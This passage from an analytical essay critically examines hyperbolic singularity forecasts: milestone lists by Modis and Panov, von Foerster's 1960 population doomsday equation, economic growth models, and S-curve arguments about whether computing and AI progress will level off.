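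Grinin and colleagues acknowledge that the future phase lengths are "highly hypothetical", and they publish the 2018 result alongside the other. But they also present the stable proportions across all four production principles as a regularity that "cannot be accidental", and they include the fourth principle in their averages, even though it agrees with the other three because they derived its figures from them.

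### Lists that end today

The Modis–Kurzweil and Panov fits include no forecast phases, so the circularity objection does not apply to them. Their weakness is the choice of milestones.

Suppose a historian picks events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, for whatever reason. The gap that begins 800 years ago lasts 400 years, so the rate there is 1/400 events per year, or 2/800. The next two rates are 1/200, or 2/400, and 1/100, or 2/200. The rate is exactly 2/x, where x is the number of years before the present. It becomes infinite when x is zero, so the calculated singularity is today. The calculation uses no information about what happened in those years. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

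More generally, if each milestone is r times closer to the end date than the last, the constant C equals r/(r − 1). Korotayev's constants of 2.054 and 1.886 correspond to values of r of about 1.95 and 2.13, so in both lists the time left before the end date roughly halves with each milestone. This comparison works only because both series, like the imaginary list, assign each rate to the beginning of its gap. If the rate were assigned to the end, exact halving would give a constant of 1 instead of 2.

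The milestones are spread very evenly on this scale. The time from ten billion years ago to one hundred years ago can be split into eight spans, each starting ten times as long ago as it ends. In order, these spans contain 3, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 3 milestones from Modis's list, and 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 from Panov's.

An even spread could arise because evolution and then technology really did accelerate along a hyperbola that ends near the present. It could also arise because historians know more about recent centuries, care more about them, and divide them more finely. The list has one entry, the first flowering plants, for tens of millions of years of change, and several for the twentieth century. The quality of the fit can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same curve.

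Bloggers questioned Kurzweil's chart soon after his book appeared. The notes to *Countdown to Singularity* explain that its axes show how long ago each event happened and how long it took for the next to arrive. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum complained that the line stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now come about a week apart. Any line of this kind has this implication, because two weeks before the present, half the remaining time is one week.

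The writer Kevin Kelly took the point further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a graph drawn in 3006 will put it in 3006. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve.

Kelly's example is good, but his explanation needs correcting. He treats the curve as exponential, and Korotayev has shown that it isn't. Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola with a fixed end date looks different from different points along it. In 2005, a curve ending in 2029 implied a turning point about every 12 years, far fewer than Drum's one a week.

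We can cut off Modis's list at earlier dates and calculate when forecasters at those times would have predicted the singularity from it. The milestones before agriculture are enough to put C at about 2, so each later gap between milestones implies a singularity at the gap's starting date plus twice its length.

| Milestone in Modis's list | Date | Years to the next | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
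| Agriculture | 9000 BCE | 6,093 | 3186 |
| The wheel and writing | 2907 BCE | 2,470 | 2033 |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 437 BCE | 997 | 1557 |
| Decimals, the fall of Rome | 560 CE | 901 | 2362 |
| Printing, the New World | 1461 | 314 | 2089 |
| The steam engine | 1775 | 125 | 2025 |
| Radio, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | 50 | 2000 |
| The structure of DNA, the transistor | 1950 | 45 | 2040 |

A forecaster in 800 would have calculated a singularity date of 1557, because the latest completed gap had ended in 560. A forecaster in Napoleon's time would have calculated 2089. Neither date falls in the forecaster's own time, so Kelly's objection fails for a fixed list. However, the calculated dates vary by centuries and settle only in the last three rows.

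A forecaster in Charlemagne's time would not have had this list. He knew nothing of multicellular life or the transistor, and he would surely have included several events from the century before Charlemagne. Kelly's phantom singularity appears only because each generation writes its own list.

Continuing the Modis–Kurzweil curve one step at a time from 1995 puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. An enthusiast could count the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition as the first and mRNA vaccines as the second, while a sceptic could reject both. Panov's method has no rule for settling this disagreement, because it applies only after someone has decided which events count as milestones.

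Early in 2026, a reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that phase transitions involve a change in the rules, and that a smooth curve can't rule one out. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed and said that such a transition could come "any day now". The selection objection undermines a method of dating, but it isn't evidence that nothing unusual will happen.

### Does the agreement between lists help?

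Korotayev's best reply is that Modis and Panov worked independently and still got almost the same equation. He corresponded with both and learned that neither had known of the other's list. He also compared their references and found no overlap. Modis relied on Western works in English, a museum timeline and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists and nine were Russian translations. Only one milestone, the origin of life four billion years ago, has roughly the same name and date in both lists.

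Korotayev says that he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw how close the two equations were, and that he still has many complaints about the choice and dating of their milestones. Neither Modis nor Panov used the equation that turned out to fit so well, which is a fair reason to doubt that they adjusted the dates to fit.

But the lists differ most over early events, which barely affect t*. To show that the lists are independent, Korotayev compares them between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has the first orangutan and Panov has symmetrical stone tools. The lists nearly match over the last 12,000 years, which do affect t*. Both include agriculture, early states and writing, the age of the Buddha and the Greeks, the end of the Roman Empire, printing, industrialisation, the middle of the twentieth century and the information networks of the 1990s. The only milestone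 in this period that Modis has and Panov lacks is the one in 1900.

Using separate sources also does not remove a bias that the sources share. Modis and Panov both looked back from about the year 2000, as did most of the writers they read. If historians generally describe the recent past in finer detail, lists made independently in Geneva and Moscow should agree about the date. A list from 1900 would be a much better test, especially if its author did not know the idea of a singularity.

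Grinin and colleagues' list adds less independent support than it seems to. They note that seven of Panov's last eight turning points involve a major technological breakthrough, and they match several of these turning points to their own phases. They acknowledge that the similarity between the resulting curves is hardly surprising.

The same list can produce quite different dates. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, dates what he calls the "Panov–Diakonov singularity" to 2004, 23 years earlier than the date from his own fit to Panov's list. A more recent analysis gives 2016.

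### Milestones as combinations

That analysis is by three physicists, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They propose a mechanism for the hyperbola based on the "adjacent possible", the set of things that are one step away from what already exists. New things arise when people (or genes, or molecules) combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of existing things. If larger combinations are progressively less likely to work, each new milestone still multiplies the rate of innovation by a constant, which is enough to produce the hyperbola.

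This improves on just fitting a curve, and it makes good sense for inventions, since a car combines an engine, wheels and a road. It makes less sense for the milestones themselves. One of Modis's is an asteroid hitting the Earth, which did not result from combining earlier milestones such as mammals and flowering plants.

The model also gives Bellina and colleagues a reason to doubt Korotayev's inflection point, because a slowdown would come from something outside the equation, such as a shortage of resources. They therefore think the singularity date has practically nothing to do with when a slowdown will occur. They add that the number of people itself grows hyperbolically, whereas with milestones only the rate does, and the total grows much more slowly. The similar equations therefore don't show that the same process is at work.

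Their own fits give 2058, plus or minus 18 years, for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016, plus or minus three years, for Panov's. They attribute the differences from Korotayev's results mainly to fitting techniques, and they stress that the results depend heavily on where each list ends. In their version the curve has to pass through the last known rate, so the date is the start of the last gap plus about twice its length.

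However, part of the disagreement seems to come from a dating error. Modis counted his years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count them back from 2020. This moves the milestone for DNA and the transistor from 1950 to 1970, and the one for the internet from 1995 to 2015. Correcting the 20-year shift changes 2058 to 2038, which is within the margin of error of Korotayev's 2029.

They also argue that the singularity disappears once the model moves in separate steps, as real history does. As an example, they forecast new milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the supposed singularity. They are right that a model advancing by a fixed time step, such as one year, can never reach infinity at a finite date. But their example advances one milestone at a time, and the gaps are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the one before. Gaps that shrink like this have a finite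 sum, as in Zeno's paradox. If we continue their sequence, infinitely many milestones fit in before about 2103, so the model still has a singularity, 45 years later than before.

Bellina and colleagues also mention a test of historical forecasts, which they credit to the 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and his co-workers. They say that Charlemagne, using data up to 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon only 30 years ahead. They show no calculation, and the example concerns population rather than milestones. The figures are also a little puzzling. World population followed its hyperbola fairly closely for centuries before 1960, so a forecaster in Napoleon's time should have found a date nearer 2026 than 1830. Perhaps the 300 and 30 years were originally the errors in such predictions. If so, the example would show forecasts converging on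 one date, which is nearly the opposite of what Bellina and colleagues conclude.

Their most useful evidence on selection comes from a different dataset, the record of United States patents. The patent office decides at the time what counts as an invention, without knowing which inventions people will remember two centuries later. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, which gives no singularity date, and the combination model doesn't produce one for patents either. Patents are an imperfect measure, since the law changes and firms file many of them for tactical reasons. They also cover only two centuries, so they could not reveal a pattern that takes millennia to appear. But they avoid the hindsight that is the main weakness of the milestone lists, and they don't show hyperbolic growth.

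## Did population and economic output keep to their faster-than-exponential curves?

World population is a fairer test of hyperbolic growth than a list of milestones, because counting people doesn't require judging which events were historic. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The day passed without incident, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), with about 8.3 billion people alive.

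### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading cyberneticist, based his argument on feedback. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each additional fly makes life harder for the rest and the population levels off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted this for creatures that can't communicate, but argued that people form coalitions against hunger, disease and weather, and that a larger coalition may protect its members better. They therefore assumed positive feedback, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people.

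To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a simple hyperbola. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent, and the stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

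The paper also confirms that the 300 years for Charlemagne and 30 years for Napoleon in Bellina and colleagues' account are errors in the predicted date. The error for Elizabeth I, who reigned between them, is 110 years, so the forecasts converge. But von Foerster and colleagues didn't print the calculation, which assumes that Charlemagne already had the right equation.

It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant all this. He had trained as a magician, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that he defended the paper against its critics without breaking character and then never wrote about population again. In the paper's best-known line, our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death", though drafts in his archive had them choking. The proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a kind of population thermostat, which would have to cut the birth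 rate by about half.

### When the curve and the population parted

The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates. Growth rates are averages for the preceding ten years.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve's growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | | |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
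| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

The equation gives a population of about 480 billion for the middle of 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July, with growth of 0.83 per cent a year.

The real population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrongly predicted two years after the paper that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, looking back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026, found that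 the hyperbola did better than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

Writers disagree about when the curve failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, while MacEachern, in an article that SciTechDaily republished as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts it at around 1993. The table suggests that both are right. Actual growth dropped below the curve's in the 1970s, but the population was already above the curve, which took about another twenty years to overtake it. The growth rate had peaked earlier, at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for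 *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The fit to earlier centuries was also less impressive than the paper suggested. The physicist Yakovenko repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Between about 1800 and 2000 the line is nearly straight and would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700, however, population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. On that curve, today's population would be about 0.8 billion. A forecaster in 1690 with perfect data and the right sort of equation would have missed von Foerster's date by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error. Someone in 200 BCE who projected Neolithic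 growth forward would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Even in the centuries when the curve fits well, the data only loosely determine the singularity's date. Yakovenko cites earlier work by Johansen and Sornette, who assumed singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A small change in the exponent can move the date by a decade.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, a forecast that already looks doubtful. The World Bank series he uses stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and if it has risen by about 70 million a year since, it passed his maximum by the middle of 2026. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow until the mid-2080s and peak at around 10.3 billion. Yakovenko's peak falls on the singularity date because his formula is symmetrical about that date, and he offers little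 demographic reason why births and deaths should balance then.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were a rather vague explanation for the curve. The economist Michael Kremer offered a better one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them. Kremer combined this with Malthus's view that, before modern times, population rose to whatever level the available technology could support.

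1. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
2. The growth rate of population is proportional to the growth rate of technology.
3. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population.

The last line is the equation for a hyperbola.

Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas divided the inhabited world into regions that could no longer exchange ideas. If he was right, the larger regions, which could support more people, should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The sample is only five regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate, but it is much better evidence for a mechanism than a high R² would be.

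The loop broke at the point where new ideas were supposed to lead to more people. According to the economic demographer Dean Spears, whom Popular Science interviewed, population had grown because better sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease helped more children survive, not because women were having many more babies. Falling deaths can add only so much to growth, because the death rate can't go below zero. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year per thousand people, so even with no deaths the population would have grown by 3.5 per cent a year. The doomsday curve needed more than that by about 1999. To stay on it, people would have had to start having larger families.

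Better technology and higher incomes had once allowed more people to live, but they later went along with fewer births. Once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Popular Science also cites education and paid work for women, access to contraception, and the move to cities, where children cost more and contribute less labour. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income at first and later falls.

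According to MacEachern, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues wanted from their peoplo-stat. Some governments, notably those of China and India, used coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it. The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because no one has shown that birth rates will settle at the level that keeps a population constant. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

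### What population's departure means for other hyperbolas

Von Foerster's curve was better supported than the curves fitted to milestone series. It described something that people can count, it stayed close to the actual population for three decades after publication, and Kremer later found a plausible cause for it. It still failed because family size changed, which no measure of fit could have revealed. A good fit to Modis's or Panov's milestones is therefore little assurance that their curves won't also fail unexpectedly.

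But the failure of one hyperbolic curve doesn't refute the others, because different processes may drive them, and each process has to be examined separately. For example, parents' decisions to have fewer children don't show that inventors are running out of things to combine.

The case is most relevant to the curve of Grinin and colleagues that ends in 2106, because they name population growth as a main source of past acceleration. On that curve, the rate of major transitions quadruples between 2026 and 2086, as the time left before 2106 falls from 80 years to 20. The United Nations projects that population will rise by only about a quarter over the same period. By Kremer's rule, the growth rate of technology would also rise by about a quarter, so something other than population growth would have to supply the rest of the acceleration.

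Population also left its curve some fifty years before the singularity date, and nothing demographically special happened in November 2026.

### Economic output

Ideas can make people richer instead of more numerous, so output might have kept following a hyperbola after population stopped doing so. For a long time, output followed an even steeper curve than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a quadratic hyperbola, C/x², where x is the number of years before the singularity. An exponent of 2 makes sense if population grows as 1/x and output per person is proportional to population, because total output, the product of the two, then grows as 1/x².

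On such a curve, output grows by 2/x a year, where x is the number of years left before the singularity, so the growth rate should double whenever the remaining time halves. Instead, growth slowed from nearly 5 per cent a year in the quarter-century before 1973 to between 3 and 4 per cent for most of the time since. Output has been growing more or less exponentially, without collapsing or levelling off.

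The earlier part of the output record is weak evidence. Nobody measured the world's output in the year 1000, so economic historians mostly multiply an estimate of population by a guess at income per person, usually not far above subsistence. For most of history, the output curve therefore largely repeats the population curve. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps in growth.

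The economist Robin Hanson had proposed such jumps in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, the economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 6 to 15 years under industry, depending on the version of the model. Growth is exponential within each mode and accelerates when the economy switches to the next. Yakovenko's switch between curves in 1693 fits this picture quite well, although both of his curves are hyperbolic. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses a different method and also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700.

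If another switch sped up growth as much as the last two did, the economy would double in days or weeks. Hanson thought his data "weakly" suggested such a switch within a century. Two previous switches can't support a much stronger claim, and they don't show what would cause a third.

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, kept the single hyperbola but added random shocks. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation in which expected growth depends on the current size of the economy, and shocks push output above or below its expected path. A good century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, while a plague or a war can set growth back for generations. Output therefore reaches infinity at a different time in each simulation, and the median date was 2047.

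This is a clear improvement on von Foerster, who treated every departure from his curve as scatter around a fixed path. Roodman also checked how well his model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth since the 1970s has been slower. The slowdown may be due to chance, which the model allows for, or the model may no longer apply. The model's range of dates can't settle this, because every simulated history follows the same equation. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite either, and took the result as a sign that the economy might be unstable over the long run.

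### Could machines restore the loop?

Since the demographic transition, a richer world has no longer produced proportionately more people. It could, however, produce more machines. If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, labour would become something that an economy can accumulate, as it accumulates factories. Twice as many machine workers with twice as much equipment would make about twice as much, and part of that output would pay for more machine workers. This alone gives exponential growth. If the machines also have ideas that raise productivity, the growth rate itself rises and Kremer's loop is complete again, with factories in place of families. (Feedback within AI research itself is a narrower version of this loop.)

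*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a general equation for a population whose members become more productive as their numbers grow. In its simplified form, the time to the singularity is τ ln(1 + 1/Ky₀), where τ is the time the population would take to grow 2.7-fold without feedback, K is the strength of the feedback, y is the population and y₀ is its starting value. If Ky₀ is 0.01, the singularity comes after 4.6τ. If the feedback is ten times weaker, it comes after 6.9τ, so weaker feedback delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. However, the simplification holds only while Ky is small, and the hyperbola appears only once Ky is large, so the derivation shows how a runaway could start but gives no reason to trust the date it gives for the singularity.

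The main economic objection is that growth depends on whatever is hardest to improve, an argument Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones develop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose that production requires ten tasks in fixed proportions, each occupying a tenth of the workforce, and machines learn to do nine of them at almost no cost. If everyone moves to the remaining task, output rises tenfold, but only once. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the tenth task. Farming is a milder precedent, since its productivity rose enormously while its share of rich economies shrank to a few per cent.

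Growth can keep speeding up if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily cheap inputs can replace scarce ones, is above 1, because spending then shifts towards the cheap, fast-improving input. If it is below 1, the slowly improving input takes a growing share of spending and holds back growth. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) tested for signs of runaway growth driven by computing. If it were close, productivity growth should be speeding up, and both capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital should be rising. Most of the tests came out negative. Where the trend was in the predicted direction, it was so slow that the economy would not reach the threshold until about the end of this century or later.

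His data ended before the recent spread of AI, so the tests need repeating. But newer models still give different results, largely because they treat the bottlenecks differently. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), calibrate a model on the history of automation in the United States and find that growth accelerates slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. Under its default assumptions, GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, produces growth far above any historical rate well before machines can do every task.

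The bottleneck argument is strong as long as people still have to do some essential task, but much weaker if machines can do that task too. That has never happened, so past automation provides little evidence about it. Businesses might also redesign their work to need less of whatever remains scarce. Some delays would remain even with unlimited machine labour, since power stations and mines take time to build. In medicine, which the Grinins expect to lead the next phase, a trial of an anti-ageing drug would still have to follow its patients for years.

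## Do exponential trends in technology continue or level off?

Kurzweil's forecast requires computing to keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate until the 2040s, but not to improve without limit. His critics reply that every exponential trend eventually levels off, forming an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to individual technologies, so the dispute is mostly about how far computing as a whole is from its limits.

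### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each method of computing follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then stalling when engineers have exhausted it. Another method then takes over near the bottom of its own S-curve, so computing as a whole keeps improving. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

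Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, showing how much computation $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

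Kurzweil also argues that the pattern occurs because better tools speed up the next round of invention. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but that computers now work out many details of their successors.

His mathematical model has three quantities: V, the computing power that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the amount spent on computing.

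1. V is proportional to W.
2. W grows at a rate proportional to N × V.

The percentage growth rate of W, and so of V, is therefore proportional to N. If spending stays constant, computing power grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more gently. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.)

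Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and he uses "singularity" for the period when the curve looks nearly vertical to people living through it. He expects physical limits to matter within a couple of centuries, but not in this century.

### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil uses the computing capacity of a human brain as the threshold for turning the curve into dates. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His formula estimates that $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second in 2000. Matching one brain takes 23 more doublings, and with each doubling taking about a year and getting shorter, the curve reaches that level around 2023.

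Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone isn't enough. He expected engineers to obtain the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design. That takes longer than developing the hardware, and he gives 2029 as the date for a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

The 2045 date for the Singularity comes from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book predicts that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, which equals the capacity of 10 billion human brains at an estimated 10¹⁶ each. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, the capacity added in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains, which Kurzweil chose as the threshold for the Singularity.

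Kurzweil points out that even a large error in the estimate for the brain would move the dates only a little. If the brain needs ten times as much computation, the trend has to run for 3.3 more doublings, or about three years. The dates are much more sensitive to the doubling time. If computation per dollar had doubled every two years from 2000 onwards, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth in 2046 and 10 billion brains' worth in about 2110. The 2045 date therefore requires the doubling time to shorten.

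The weakest step in the argument is the inference from computing power to human-level ability. Cheap enough hardware might exist for decades before researchers find the right program, or a clever program might need far less computation than the brain seems to use. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before or after the date forecast for the hardware.

Forecasts also depend on which trend is extrapolated. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a sensible measure of technical power in 1904 but later stopped tracking progress in general, and the same could happen to computation per dollar, which is a sensible measure today.

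### Where is the ceiling?

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil used, is the most persistent defender of the view that technological growth follows an S-curve. He reviewed Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and developed his objections in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). An S-curve describes logistic growth, whose rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. At first the remaining growth hardly changes, so the curve looks exponential. Modis thinks a series of small S-curves also levels off eventually, because they fit inside a large S-curve.

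The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
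| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After twelve years and six doublings, the two technologies are only about 6 per cent apart, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By the time the gap is obvious, the first technology is close to the middle of its curve. In general, when an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p), which is 11 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling and 100 per cent at half. The gap reaches 15 per cent, which Modis considers clearly visible, when the S-curve is at 13 per cent of its ceiling.

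The ceiling affects the timing less. Raising it tenfold delays the midpoint by less than seven years, from year 20 to about year 27. A forecaster who badly misjudges how far a technology will go can therefore still predict roughly when it will slow down.

Modis estimates a trend's ceiling from the moment when the trend starts to have serious effects on society. In American oil production, microprocessors and world population, he places this moment at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. If computing has just reached that point, as Kurzweil claims, it can grow only about 14-fold more. But three examples are weak evidence for a rule, especially when Modis picks the moment in each case by judgement. The physical limit also seems to be far higher. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second, vastly more than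 any machine today. Engineers may never get close to that, but Modis's rule doesn't explain why they would fall short.

Several of his own ceilings turned out to be too low. American oil output was past the midpoint of his curve and should have kept falling. But fracking, a new method that started a new S-curve, raised annual output above its 1970 peak. He forecast that growth in American GDP would slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew by about a third in the next twelve years, compared with about a quarter in the previous twelve. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of the population in the United States and, for some time, at 33 per cent outside America and Europe. By 2025 about three-quarters of the world's population was online.

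Modis's forecast does better by his own count of milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says an exponential trend predicted major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. But this comparison, like the singularity dates, depends on which events count as milestones.

People often announce a plateau too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes official forecasters who expected year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it kept growing. Early in 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to a well-known graph of AI capabilities, and the next model released was well above the path the team considered likely.

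However, the same essay contains a strong counterexample to Kurzweil. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Faster aircraft were physically possible, but nobody had enough reason to pay for them. A cascade can therefore end even when another technology is available in principle.

Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting a poorly understood trend, by default, to last about as long again as it already has. In its version of this rule, a trend that has run for t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending in the next s years. The current expansion of AI began around 2019, so in 2026 the rule gives it a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years and a 73 per cent chance of ending before 2045. But the fall in the price of computing goes back to about 1890, so the rule gives it only a 12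 per cent chance of ending before 2045. The rule doesn't settle the argument between Modis and Kurzweil, because the result depends on whether the relevant trend is one S-curve or the whole cascade of them.

Modis argues that growth can level off even without a physical limit, because societies restrain trends that become dangerous, as they did with road deaths. Negative feedback from people may therefore slow a trend long before physics does. The current debate over whether to "pace the frontier" of AI, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises, could lead to such restraint.

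### Did AI development peak in 2024?

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the cascade to AI and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They fit the sum of three logistic curves to their main data, the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

| Wave | Fastest point | Systems added by the end | Approximate span |
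|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 | 1967–2020 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 | 2009–2040 |

The third wave fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth. On the fitted curve, researchers add about 96 notable systems in 2024 and about half as many in 2032. A separate fit to the number of AI papers also peaks around 2024.

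The three-wave model has an R² of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential, but with ten adjustable parameters it ought to fit well. The log-periodic power law fits almost equally well, with an R² of 0.9995 and a practically identical score on a test that penalises extra parameters. Physicists use this curve to describe financial bubbles, and in its standard form the growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. Jin and colleagues' data therefore don't show whether growth is about to slow down or is heading for a singularity.

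The data also stop a year before the supposed peak, when the fitted wave had reached only about 42 per cent of its ceiling. When Jin and colleagues fit the groups separately, the peaks fall in late 2017 for universities, late 2022 for companies and late 2021 for their joint projects, all earlier than the peak for the total. These differences suggest that the 2024 date is less certain than the close fit implies.

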